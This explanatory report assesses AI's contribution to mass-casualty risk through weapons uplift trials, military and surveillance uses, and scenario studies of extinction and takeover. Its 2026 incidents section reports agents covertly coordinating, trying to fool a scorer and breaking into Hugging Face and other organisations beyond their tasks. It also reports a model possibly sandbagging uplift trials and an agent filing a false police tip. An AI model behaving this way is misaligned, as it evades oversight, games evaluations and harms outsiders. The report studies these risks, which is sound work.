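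Bad advice may have held participants back as much as poor lab skills did. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks from Hong and colleagues' trial. They looked at the DNA task, in which participants first chose materials and a method, a step they could do entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 participants had requested the right materials and only 12 had completed the task, which suggested that the lab work was the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked, and the success rate for the lab work was 41% of those 29, rather than 21% of the 56.

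If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, better software could have prevented a fair part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

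### Trials with 2026 models

No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published, so we still don't know whether the models' better advice produces better results. The available trials are small, and most used written tasks rather than laboratory work.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment by Reflection, an AI company. Novices planned how to reconstruct a virus, using either Reflection's new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, a rival's model that anyone can download. Specialists checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. Reflection concluded that neither model offered novices material uplift, but acknowledged that the sample was small and that one result was an outlier. The experiment could show which model helped more, but it couldn't show that neither helped, because it had no group working without a model.

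Anthropic ran several exercises with experts before releasing Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. In one, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. The comparison group was so small that one unusually good or bad chemist could change the result. In another, five teams worked on a catastrophic biological scenario. Each team had a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced AI user.

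Anthropic reports that specialists who tested the model for chemical weapons risks rated its help as close to a specialist's, and higher than the typical rating in biology. Its plans were plausible on paper but depended on untested physical steps that the model could not solve. It also made arithmetic errors, and its first drafts were too optimistic. These ratings are expert opinions about how much the model helped, which are weaker evidence than a measured difference between groups.

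*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that a model may underperform in an uplift trial if it recognises the trial, which could explain a dip in estimated uplift for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Across model generations, the paper finds large uplift in access to information, but low and uncertain uplift over the full process of making a weapon, with no steady rise.

Trials of chatbots also leave out specialised biological models. CSIS describes researchers who used AI trained on genomes to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. This took expert staff and a good laboratory, so it is weak evidence about novices, but such help could matter to a state programme. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reports that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools surveyed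 have safeguards.

### What developers conclude about their own models

Anthropic uses two thresholds to classify its chemical and biological findings. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon that could cause such damage.

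In June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it wasn't fully confident that the model had. The main evidence was that the model's information could save even experts substantial time. This precautionary judgement doesn't conflict with the null result from Hong and colleagues, who measured whether novices completed laboratory tasks with older models. Anthropic was deciding whether a newer model was capable enough to need strong safeguards.

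Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. The model was weak at generating open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors. But without its safeguards, it could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team working on a new biological weapon and materially increase its chances of success. Anthropic therefore released a restricted version, Claude Fable 5, to the public. It thought a highly capable state might still have a significant chance of gaining access to the unrestricted abilities, for instance by stealing the model. It rated the overall risk of catastrophe from new weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model.

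The wording of the threshold affects that verdict. Under the definition that *CB Threat Models* gives for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, a model would reach CB-2 if it significantly helped threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. By June, the definition required the model to substitute for the experts. Speeding up an expert team and materially improving its chances looks much like significant help, so Mythos 5 might have reached CB-2 under the earlier wording if the weapons were damaging enough.

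Anthropic reached the same verdict, CB-1 but not CB-2, for Claude Opus 5 in July and, "with some uncertainty", for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. MCNAIR, which reviewed the September decision from outside, noted that the newest automated test for CB-2 it knew of dated from May. If tests stay the same while models improve, they become less able to show how close a model is to the CB-2 threshold.

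Developers know their models best and can test versions without safeguards. But they also have a commercial interest in releasing their models, and they write the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. Anthropic's statement that its own model could help weapons teams is more credible than a reassurance would be, because it goes against that interest. It is still a judgement about capability, not a measured increase in the chance of an attack.

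### Deciding how much uplift counts

Gupta and colleagues, who work mainly at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, use what they call a threshold-exceedance method. Before collecting any results, researchers define who counts as a non-expert, which attacks are in scope and how large an improvement must be to count. The team used this method to test an unreleased AI model by having 527 participants plan hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI.

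One group planned with AI from the start, and another used only the internet. A third planned with the internet on the first day and revised its plans with AI on the second. This design separately measures how much AI helps people write a new plan and how much it helps them improve an existing one. AI counts as giving *material uplift* if at least one score improves in both comparisons and each improvement is statistically significant and is at least 10% of the scale.

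| Type of attack | Material uplift | AI instruction rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 11% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 21% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | Not estimated |

The last two columns give experts' estimates for plans made with AI, using the lowest of several averages. *Mass casualties* means at least 100 people killed or injured. The nuclear scenario involved smuggling material rather than setting off a bomb. In the chemical case, the model often gave expert-level instruction, but plans made with it were not materially better than plans made with the internet, which is a good reason not to judge uplift from a model's answers alone.

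Only the radiological plans met the rule, and among these the clearest improvement Gupta and colleagues describe was in plans written from scratch. Radioactive material doesn't multiply after release, so this finding is more relevant to the number of attacks than to the worst case. Amazon then changed the model, and in a second test it no longer exceeded the limits.

A fixed rule stops researchers from choosing a standard that suits their results. But requiring an improvement of 10% of the scale makes it easy to miss changes in rare events, because the chance of mass casualties has to rise by 10 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100%. Suppose the biological plans would have had a 1% chance of causing mass casualties without AI and a 2.6% chance with it. The rule would count that change as immaterial, even though the chance more than doubled. For attacks that could start a pandemic, a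 ratio would be a better measure, although small probabilities are hard to estimate, and the ratios between them are very uncertain.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) sets out a six-step procedure for estimating marginal risk, and uplift trials supply evidence for only part of it. The trials do not show how many people would attempt an attack, whether a supplier would refuse to sell them DNA, or how quickly doctors would notice an outbreak. Even a small uplift could add a lot of risk if it reached many people.

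### The choice of baseline

Hong and colleagues used a baseline without AI, while Reflection compared Beam with a rival's model. Developers also compare new models with their own earlier or stronger ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not go beyond the abilities of the company's most capable model, and Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 in similar terms.

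A company about to release a model can sensibly compare it with a rival's model that attackers can already download, because withholding an equally capable model may protect nobody. But this comparison doesn't measure the harm that both models make possible.

Comparing each model only with the previous one hides the cumulative effect, and the increase from one model to the next may be too small for a trial to detect. To use invented figures, suppose 5% of novices can complete some dangerous task without AI, and each new model makes success 1.2 times as likely as the one before.

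| Model | Novices who succeed | Compared with the previous model | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | – | – |
| First | 6.0% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| Second | 7.2% | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Fourth | 10.4% | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |
| Eighth | 21.5% | 1.2 times | 4.3 times |

A trial would need about 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the first step, from 5% to 6%. Even the last step, from 17.9% to 21.5%, would need about 1,900 people per group. With trials the size of Hong and colleagues', a developer could test all eight models against their predecessors and probably find no significant difference most of the time. A single trial comparing the eighth model with no AI would need fewer than a hundred people per group to detect the total increase, from 5% to 21.5%.

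Comparing against a group without AI is therefore usually the most efficient way to detect a large cumulative effect, but such a group is becoming harder to maintain. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries that search engines now show, and four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally to help with the study. As AI becomes part of ordinary software, a group without it will increasingly resemble the public of a few years ago rather than today's public, which makes it the right comparison for measuring what AI has added since then.

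## AI in war, repression and unauthorised attacks so far

Uplift trials measure what AI might add to attacks that nobody has carried out. But armies and police forces already use AI against real people, and in 2026 AI agents broke into organisations that nobody had told them to attack. When a state was already at war or detaining people, it is hard to estimate what would have happened without AI.

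### Target selection in Gaza

The most detailed account of AI in a bombing campaign is Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender was software that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. They said it marked up to 37,000 people as suspects in the first weeks of the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was male. The officers also said that a manual check of a sample had found errors in about 10% of cases, and that commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

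The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described its systems as tools for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Abraham's sources were anonymous, so the figures are less certain than their precision suggests.

If these figures are roughly right, the software saved a great deal of work. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, while one analyst spending two hours on each would need about 37 years.

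By the end of 2025 Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 dead, including civilians and fighters. Counting those as deaths caused by AI would be a mistake. Many of the strikes may not have involved Lavender. When it did supply a name, people decided to attack, often chose to strike when the suspect was at home, and set the number of bystanders they were willing to kill. Without the software, Israel would have had the same air force and presumably the same war aims.

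How many fewer people would have died without AI depends on what was limiting the bombing. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that analysts used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system had produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. If a shortage of targets was the limit, AI probably increased the number of strikes and deaths. But if commanders would have bombed just as much on weaker intelligence, AI may have had more effect on who was killed than on how many people were.

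Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 people died in strikes that AI had suggested, and that without AI the air force would have killed 15,000 people in other strikes instead. AI would then have caused 5,000 additional deaths. Nobody can observe how many people would have died without AI, and the number could even exceed 20,000, in which case AI would have saved lives. The number of civilian deaths allowed per target probably mattered at least as much as the software, because a commander who accepts 15 civilian deaths for each junior militant will kill many bystanders even with a target list that has no mistakes.

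### Drones in Ukraine

Human pilots have flown most of the small attack drones in Ukraine, watching through a camera. AI has contributed mainly by guiding the last part of the flight. The pilot picks a target, and if jamming then breaks the radio link, software keeps the drone on course. In a 2025 report for CSIS, the analyst Kateryna Bondar wrote that this kind of autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Using the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones needed for each hit fell from nearly seven to between one and two.

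A fivefold rise in accuracy does not mean five times as many deaths, because soldiers respond by staying under cover and both armies also have artillery, mines and drones without guidance software. The war in Ukraine had already killed a huge number of people before such software became common. Drones can also kill civilians without autonomy. United Nations monitors found that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties in Ukraine in January 2025 than any other weapon, although their cameras should have let the pilots see whom they were attacking.

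Weapons that choose their own targets may have been used in combat in Libya. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces there had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of the drones had killed anyone without a human selecting the target.

A small drone usually kills a few people at most, so the number of people drones could kill depends on how many are used, much as a chemical weapon's possible death toll depends on the amount of poison. Ukraine built roughly two million drones in 2024. At that rate, killing 10% of humanity would take 400 years, even if every drone killed one person. Factories could make far more, but a country able to build hundreds of millions of armed drones could probably build nuclear weapons with much less effort.

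### Surveillance in Xinjiang

Police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang have used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in a campaign against Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples. The system combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and police visits, and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch examined the mobile app that officers used with it in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The app directed officers towards 36 types of people and treated behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door as suspicious.

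Leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 show that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them, nearly two thirds, to internment camps, which they called education and training, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. Outside estimates put the total number interned at a million or more.

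Much of the system appeared to use simple rules (if a person does this, flag them) rather than anything like a modern AI model. China could have interned a million people without the platform. Stalin's secret police used quotas, denunciations and paper files to arrest about 1.5 million people in 1937 and 1938, and shot more than 680,000 of them. Without the platform, China might have had more trouble finding people whom no neighbour or informer had reported, but the leaked figures do not show how many of the 15,683 would have escaped detention.

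The campaign in Xinjiang was one of the most heavily computerised campaigns of repression so far, but it still needed one of the largest workforces. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted around 100,000 police and security jobs advertised there in about a year from August 2016. Human Rights Watch reported that the government also sent more than a million officials to stay in people's homes.

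### Whether AI removes the need for cooperation

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that anyone who wanted to seize power has so far needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to carry out orders. If more capable AI systems could fight, spy and run a government, a leader would no longer depend on the consent of soldiers and officials.

Davidson and his co-authors worry about three developments in particular. A head of state or company might deploy AI systems that obey him personally rather than the law. Someone might build hidden loyalties into AI systems that others then deploy throughout a government or army. A few people might have sole access to the best AI for planning, hacking and weapons design. Their proposed safeguards include training AI to refuse to help with coups, auditing it for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions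 access to the strongest systems.

People have sometimes changed the course of events by refusing to use force. In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. AI operating the weapons might not have refused.

States that set out to kill have rarely lacked willing participants. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), Browning describes how the commander of a German police battalion offered in July 1942 to excuse older men who did not feel up to shooting the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. Only about a dozen of almost 500 men stepped forward at once. Others dropped out once the shooting began, but Browning estimates that at least 80% of those ordered to shoot carried on until about 1,500 people were dead. In Rwanda, the organisers of the 1994 genocide found roughly 200,000 people to take part.

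This reply is convincing for a secure government that wants to destroy a minority, because such a government can usually find enough killers. It is less convincing for a coup, where soldiers may have to fire on people like themselves and may doubt that the plotters will win. It also becomes less convincing as the number of intended victims grows. At Rwanda's average of 2.5 deaths per participant, killing 800 million people would take 320 million killers, which no government could recruit.

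Nuclear weapons have already removed much of that limit. An American missile submarine has a crew of about 155 and carries around 90 warheads. At 82,000 direct deaths per warhead, the rate in the largest modelled nuclear war, its missiles would kill about 7.4 million people, or nearly 48,000 per crew member. The crew could still refuse an order to fire, but they are few and trained to obey. AI would therefore add less to the number of people a small group can kill than to the number it can govern afterwards. An AI police force could search houses and collect taxes, which missiles cannot do, so the argument about cooperation is at least as much about permanent tyranny as about mass killing.

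### Whether AI makes war more likely

AI could also increase deaths by making wars more frequent. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, a RAND paper by Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, describes how this might happen. AI might make one country strong enough to be tempted into aggression, or frighten its rival into attacking before that happens. It might lead governments to expect only small losses from war, or cause so much upheaval at home that leaders look for an enemy abroad. Military AI might start a crisis by accident, and AI advisers might give leaders bad or overly hawkish advice.

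Burdette and his co-authors think none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to contain crises, nuclear weapons deter attack, and human oversight and diplomatic channels catch some mistakes. On this view, wars begin mainly for political reasons, and a new technology matters only as far as it changes the decision to fight.

That exception may be larger than it sounds, because technology affects what leaders believe about their chances of winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that AI can't be counted like aircraft or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. Rivals are then likely to disagree about which is stronger, and if each believes it is ahead, both may expect to win. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* raises a similar worry, citing the overconfidence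 that new technology encouraged before the First World War.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, but that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expresses less confidence that humans will keep control of the launch decision. The Soviet Union built a partly automated "dead hand" system to ensure retaliation, and a state that is losing ground might want something similar. The same work acknowledges, however, that handing decisions to AI could make them more rational.

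Estimates of the likelihood of such a war differ, but even a small increase in its probability could add many expected deaths. One of the extrapolations from past wars gave a 2.5% chance per century of a war with more than a billion deaths. If AI raised that chance by a tenth, to 2.75%, it would add at least 2.5 million expected deaths per century, or 25,000 a year. That figure is consistent with believing that AI will probably never cause a major war.

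### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were not working for a government, and nobody had asked them to attack the company. When OpenAI first admitted the breach, it described a single agent that had escaped from a security test (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*), but there turned out to be about 700 agents.

That figure comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Over six days at OpenAI's offices, they studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them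 found a way to communicate. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, agents had been leaving one another notes since May. OpenAI took the compromised service offline and rebuilt it in early July, but agents soon used it to communicate again.

Each agent was assigned to break into a piece of practice software through one particular flaw. The test designers estimated that this was impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs. Many agents with an impossible task tried to fool the automated scorer instead, and they divided the work among themselves. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for records that would explain how the scorer worked. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group.

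The agents attacked a company because they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had never set up that check, and within hours of finding one another the agents already had a way to produce answers that the scorer would have accepted, so the attack was unnecessary.

The agents joined the attack because they thought it would help the group's research and were inclined to help their peers, not out of hostility. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part, though some perhaps only briefly.

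The known damage was modest. Hugging Face found no unauthorised release and no effect on the material it hosts for the public, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents*. Wijk and colleagues did not assess how far the intrusion went. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but OpenAI says agents kept compromising OpenAI's own systems afterwards.

The investigators had too much data to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had powered about 5% of the agents. It made errors that they took some time to notice, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that one investigator half-seriously called the work a "slop-vestigation". The evidence that the attack happened and for the number of participants is strong, but the detailed account of motives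 is less certain.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which gives Cotra's personal view, calls the incident a major warning shot and perhaps the last. She wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The agents' persistence and cooperation support her alarm. But to take over, AI systems would have to keep control while people tried to stop them, and these agents lost their foothold in Hugging Face once the company acted. They also needed OpenAI's computers to run.

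The attack is also relevant to the argument about cooperation. Nine out of ten agents joined a project they recognised as wrong, which a would-be dictator might find useful in a workforce. But the agents were also breaking their owner's rules, so a dictator could not assume that they would obey him.

### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. According to Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control*, one unreleased Anthropic model stopped its attack when it recognised the target was real. Anthropic called this a good sign but said it needed more tests before drawing firm conclusions.

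Some later cases involved governments. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian national healthcare database while doing research, a breach that became public in September. Mint describes OpenAI agents that entered websites linked to the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. In October Anthropic confirmed that Claude had got past a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia for a statistics project. It said Claude had not downloaded individual voting records or changed any election data.

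Another agent did harm even though nothing was blocking its task. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide. This was closer to carelessness than to aggression, but a false tip can waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

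The latest of these cases came from an experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, which relays a report from the news site BleepingComputer, the company asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist. It repeatedly told them never to give up, but did not tell them to hack anything. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research group that runs the mathematics test. They looked for administrators' login details and posed as staff. When the experimenters moved them to a copy of the site, some recognised the copy and went back to the real site. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

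Infosecurity Magazine lists conditions that make such behaviour more likely: the task is very hard or impossible, only the final answer counts, the agents have many tools, and harm to outsiders does not affect the score. Several of these cases fit those conditions, which also exist outside laboratories. For example, a company that tells an agent to win a contract by any means may create them without noticing.

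The cases therefore show that an AI system can attack people its users never meant to harm, without any hostility towards them. Many human perpetrators have also hurt people who were merely in the way, but the agents' goals were trivial by comparison, as they broke into a company to pass a test. Wijk and colleagues did not study whether the agents would have done anything more harmful. OpenAI had also set the agents a hacking exercise and switched off filters that would probably have blocked many of their actions.

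### What the absence of deaths can show

No AI is known to have carried out a mass killing on its own. Automated systems have been involved in individual deaths. In 2018, for example, an Uber test car accidentally struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The AI agents of 2026 are not known to have killed anyone. Judged only by the record so far, human violence has been far worse.

This record is weak evidence about what AI could do because it is so short. If disasters happen at a constant average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−rt). That chance falls to 5% when rt is about 3, so t years without a disaster rule out only rates above about 3/t at the usual 95% confidence level. Agents able to sustain an attack for several days have existed for perhaps a year, so their record is compatible with as many as three disasters a year. It would take about 300 years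 without a disaster to show that the rate was below one per century. Even the eight decades without a nuclear war since 1945 rule out only an annual chance above roughly 4%.

Applying the same rule to agents instead of years may give much more data. If developers have run a million agents and none has killed anyone, the rule puts the chance of a killing below three in a million per run. That limit would still allow 3,000 killings in a year with a billion runs. The calculation also assumes that each run is a separate and equally good test. But hundreds of agents acted together in July, and hardly any agent has controlled a weapon, a laboratory or a power station, so a million runs may include very few real opportunities to kill.

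A year in which AI causes no mass killing should therefore change people's minds only slightly. Suppose someone gives equal weight to two views, that AI has a 10% chance of causing a mass killing in any year and that the chance is 0.1%. After a year without one, the weight on the more worrying view falls from 50% to about 47%. If the pessimist expects the danger to come only from more capable systems, such a year is no evidence against that view.

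Less serious incidents are more informative because there are more of them. OpenAI and Anthropic may have tens of thousands of agent-related breaches to investigate, according to ITPro. If, for illustration, there were 20,000 a year and one in 10,000 reached a system that lives depended on, such as a hospital's or a water company's, investigators could study what the agents did in two such cases a year without waiting for a death.

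## Scenario studies of AI killing most or all people

No AI has carried out a mass killing, so researchers use scenarios to study whether one could kill most of humanity. They set out the steps by which AI might do so, then ask what each step would require and what could prevent it. A scenario can show that a disaster is physically possible or reveal an obstacle that earlier writers missed, but it can't show how likely the disaster is. Adding detail often makes a scenario seem more probable, even though each added step is another that could fail.

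Sceptics had asked for this kind of detail. Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* objected that a prominent open letter raised alarming questions about AI without describing any specific way AI could cause extinction.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025 Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer, who describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, had thought pandemics and nuclear war were more tangible dangers than AI. The team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat", because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. The researchers then tried to disprove it. They examined whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try, and did not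 count disasters that left survivors.

The RAND team began with nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the team's report at length, lists three ways AI might cause one. A government might build AI into its launch decisions, AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or false data, or AI might gain control of the weapons without permission. The team found no plausible way any of these could cause extinction. Even if an AI fired all 12,000 or so warheads, there would be too few to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. This conclusion is consistent with the most pessimistic famine model, in which about a billion people would still have food.

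Pathogens came closer to causing extinction. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave 800,000 of 8 billion people alive, and that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000, a disease would have to kill all but one person in 1.6 million.

A disease would also have to reach nearly everyone. In the simple epidemic model, if each case initially infects five others, about 0.7% of people never catch the disease, or 56 million people today. For fewer than 5,000 people to escape infection, the germ would have to be about as contagious as measles, with each case initially infecting 14 others, and people would have to keep mixing normally while everyone around them died.

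RAND's team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected. If two diseases each killed 99.99% of people, and surviving one gave no advantage against the other, only about 80 people would be left. But communities that had cut themselves off would avoid both diseases, so the AI would have to find them and kill them some other way. The researchers couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but they did not rule it out.

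The last method the team considered was heating the planet on purpose. Industry can make greenhouse gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would leave nowhere for humans to live. Ordinary climate change would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. The team called deliberate heating "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, though it could not say how AI would be instrumental. People could in principle do this without AI, so part of the danger belongs in the baseline.

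Hiding such a project would be very hard. Making 300 million tonnes over 20 years would mean making 15 million tonnes a year. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that someone was releasing roughly 13,000 tonnes a year of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer. A secret programme that leaked a thousandth of its output would release 15,000 tonnes a year, and monitoring stations would probably detect this if they were measuring the leaked gas.

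Each of these verdicts covers a single method, but the team acknowledged that a capable attacker would probably combine methods. A less deadly pathogen could be enough if nuclear weapons then hit the places where people had survived. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so an attack could lead to extinction without directly killing the last few thousand people.

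### Four capabilities

RAND's researchers concluded that an AI would need all four of the capabilities in the table to cause human extinction. For each capability, the table shows how the human killers who came closest to having it compare.

| Capability | Closest human precedent | What those people lacked |
|---|---|---|
| An aim of causing extinction | Aum Shinrikyo and R.I.S.E. | The means |
| Control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants | The nuclear powers | The aim, and on RAND's verdict enough destructive power |
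| Ability to get people to help and to avoid detection | Nazi Germany in Operation Reinhard | An aim of killing everyone |
| Ability to survive and operate without people | None | – |

Only the last has no precedent. Every human killer has depended on other people for food, fuel and spare parts, and one who killed everyone would die too. No one has combined the other three, either. The groups that wanted to end humanity were small and not very competent, while the states with enough power wanted to rule people or destroy particular groups.

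For now, an AI depends on people even more than a dictator does. The RAND team expected that a pandemic severe enough to threaten extinction would almost certainly shut down the infrastructure that AI runs on, so the AI would stop working before it could hunt down the survivors. This protection would weaken if robots could run power stations and repair one another.

Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone will build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed some of these abilities, though only against computer systems and only for a few days.

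An attacker might not need all four. For the greenhouse gas scenario, the researchers listed only three minimum requirements: large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the aim of causing extinction. They left out the ability to survive without people, presumably because the gases would keep heating the planet after the AI had stopped working. In principle, a human group prepared to die could also meet those three requirements.

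### Taking control before killing

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argued that RAND had tested the wrong kind of attack. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They use enough force to end resistance, and then they can do what they like with the population. An AI that gained control this way could cause extinction later "by any means and over any timespan".

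The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. By its figures, the bombing killed 1,150 people and led 9 million to surrender, or about one death for every 7,800 inhabitants. The occupation that followed supports the argument even better, because the Germans could kill far more people once they controlled the country. They deported Dutch Jews by train, and about 84,000 of the 117,000 Jews in Tammes's data did not survive, over 70 times the number killed in the bombing.

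But Germany's control of the Netherlands lasted only five years. The Dutch government had escaped to London, and Germany's enemies kept fighting. The Observatory's argument holds only if the AI no longer has any serious enemies.

Even then, unlimited time would be a great advantage only if the AI had almost no chance of losing control in any given year, because the risk adds up. Suppose an AI reduced the population by 2% a year and had a 1% chance of losing control each year. It would need about 700 years to get from 8 billion people to 5,000, and would have only about one chance in 1,100 of keeping control that long. With the same yearly risk, an AI that could prevent all births would need little more than a century, and would have about a one in three chance of keeping control throughout.

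RAND assumed that people would remain free to hide, isolate themselves and fight back. That is reasonable if the AI attacks from a weak or hidden position, but not if it already runs the police and the food supply. The Observatory assumed that the AI had already taken control of the world, which is the hardest step. To do so, it would have needed to control physical systems and get help from people, so it would have faced the same difficulty earlier.

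RAND and the Observatory disagree less about how the AI would act in the physical world. RAND's team thought a biological attack would require either human help or generally capable robots. The Observatory took RAND to mean that robots were necessary, and suggested that the AI could instead steal money and hire people, or manipulate them through the media. It conceded that all this was speculative, and one reader asked for an example of a strategy that would work.

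The Observatory also complained that RAND had considered only three weapons, when an AI far cleverer than its researchers might find others. RAND's study can't rule out other methods, but no study could, and nobody can check an argument that relies on unknown methods.

### Five kinds of perpetrator

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies scenarios of omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. It groups them by whether anyone intended the killing and, if so, whether the intent came from a state, another institution, a few individuals or an AI. It includes a story for each case.

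| Who means to kill | What happens | How most people die |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy and politics, and solar panels replace farmland | Starvation |
| States | Countries give their drone fleets fixed rules for retaliation, and small violations escalate | A global war |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their governments, and one releases a pathogen after making a vaccine for its own staff | Disease |
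| Individuals | People who want to end humanity rehearse a worldwide attack in simulations until it works | The attack and the conflicts it causes |
| AI | An AI obtains a more capable system, wins a war with human allies and later uses the survivors as raw material | The war, then the harvesting of human bodies |

The categories cover every case because somebody either meant to kill or did not. A story that fits more than one category goes under the first that applies. Intentional omnicide includes stories in which someone meant to kill only some people, such as a war that one country starts against another and that ends up killing nearly everyone. The last two stories are the only ones in which anyone sets out to kill all humans.

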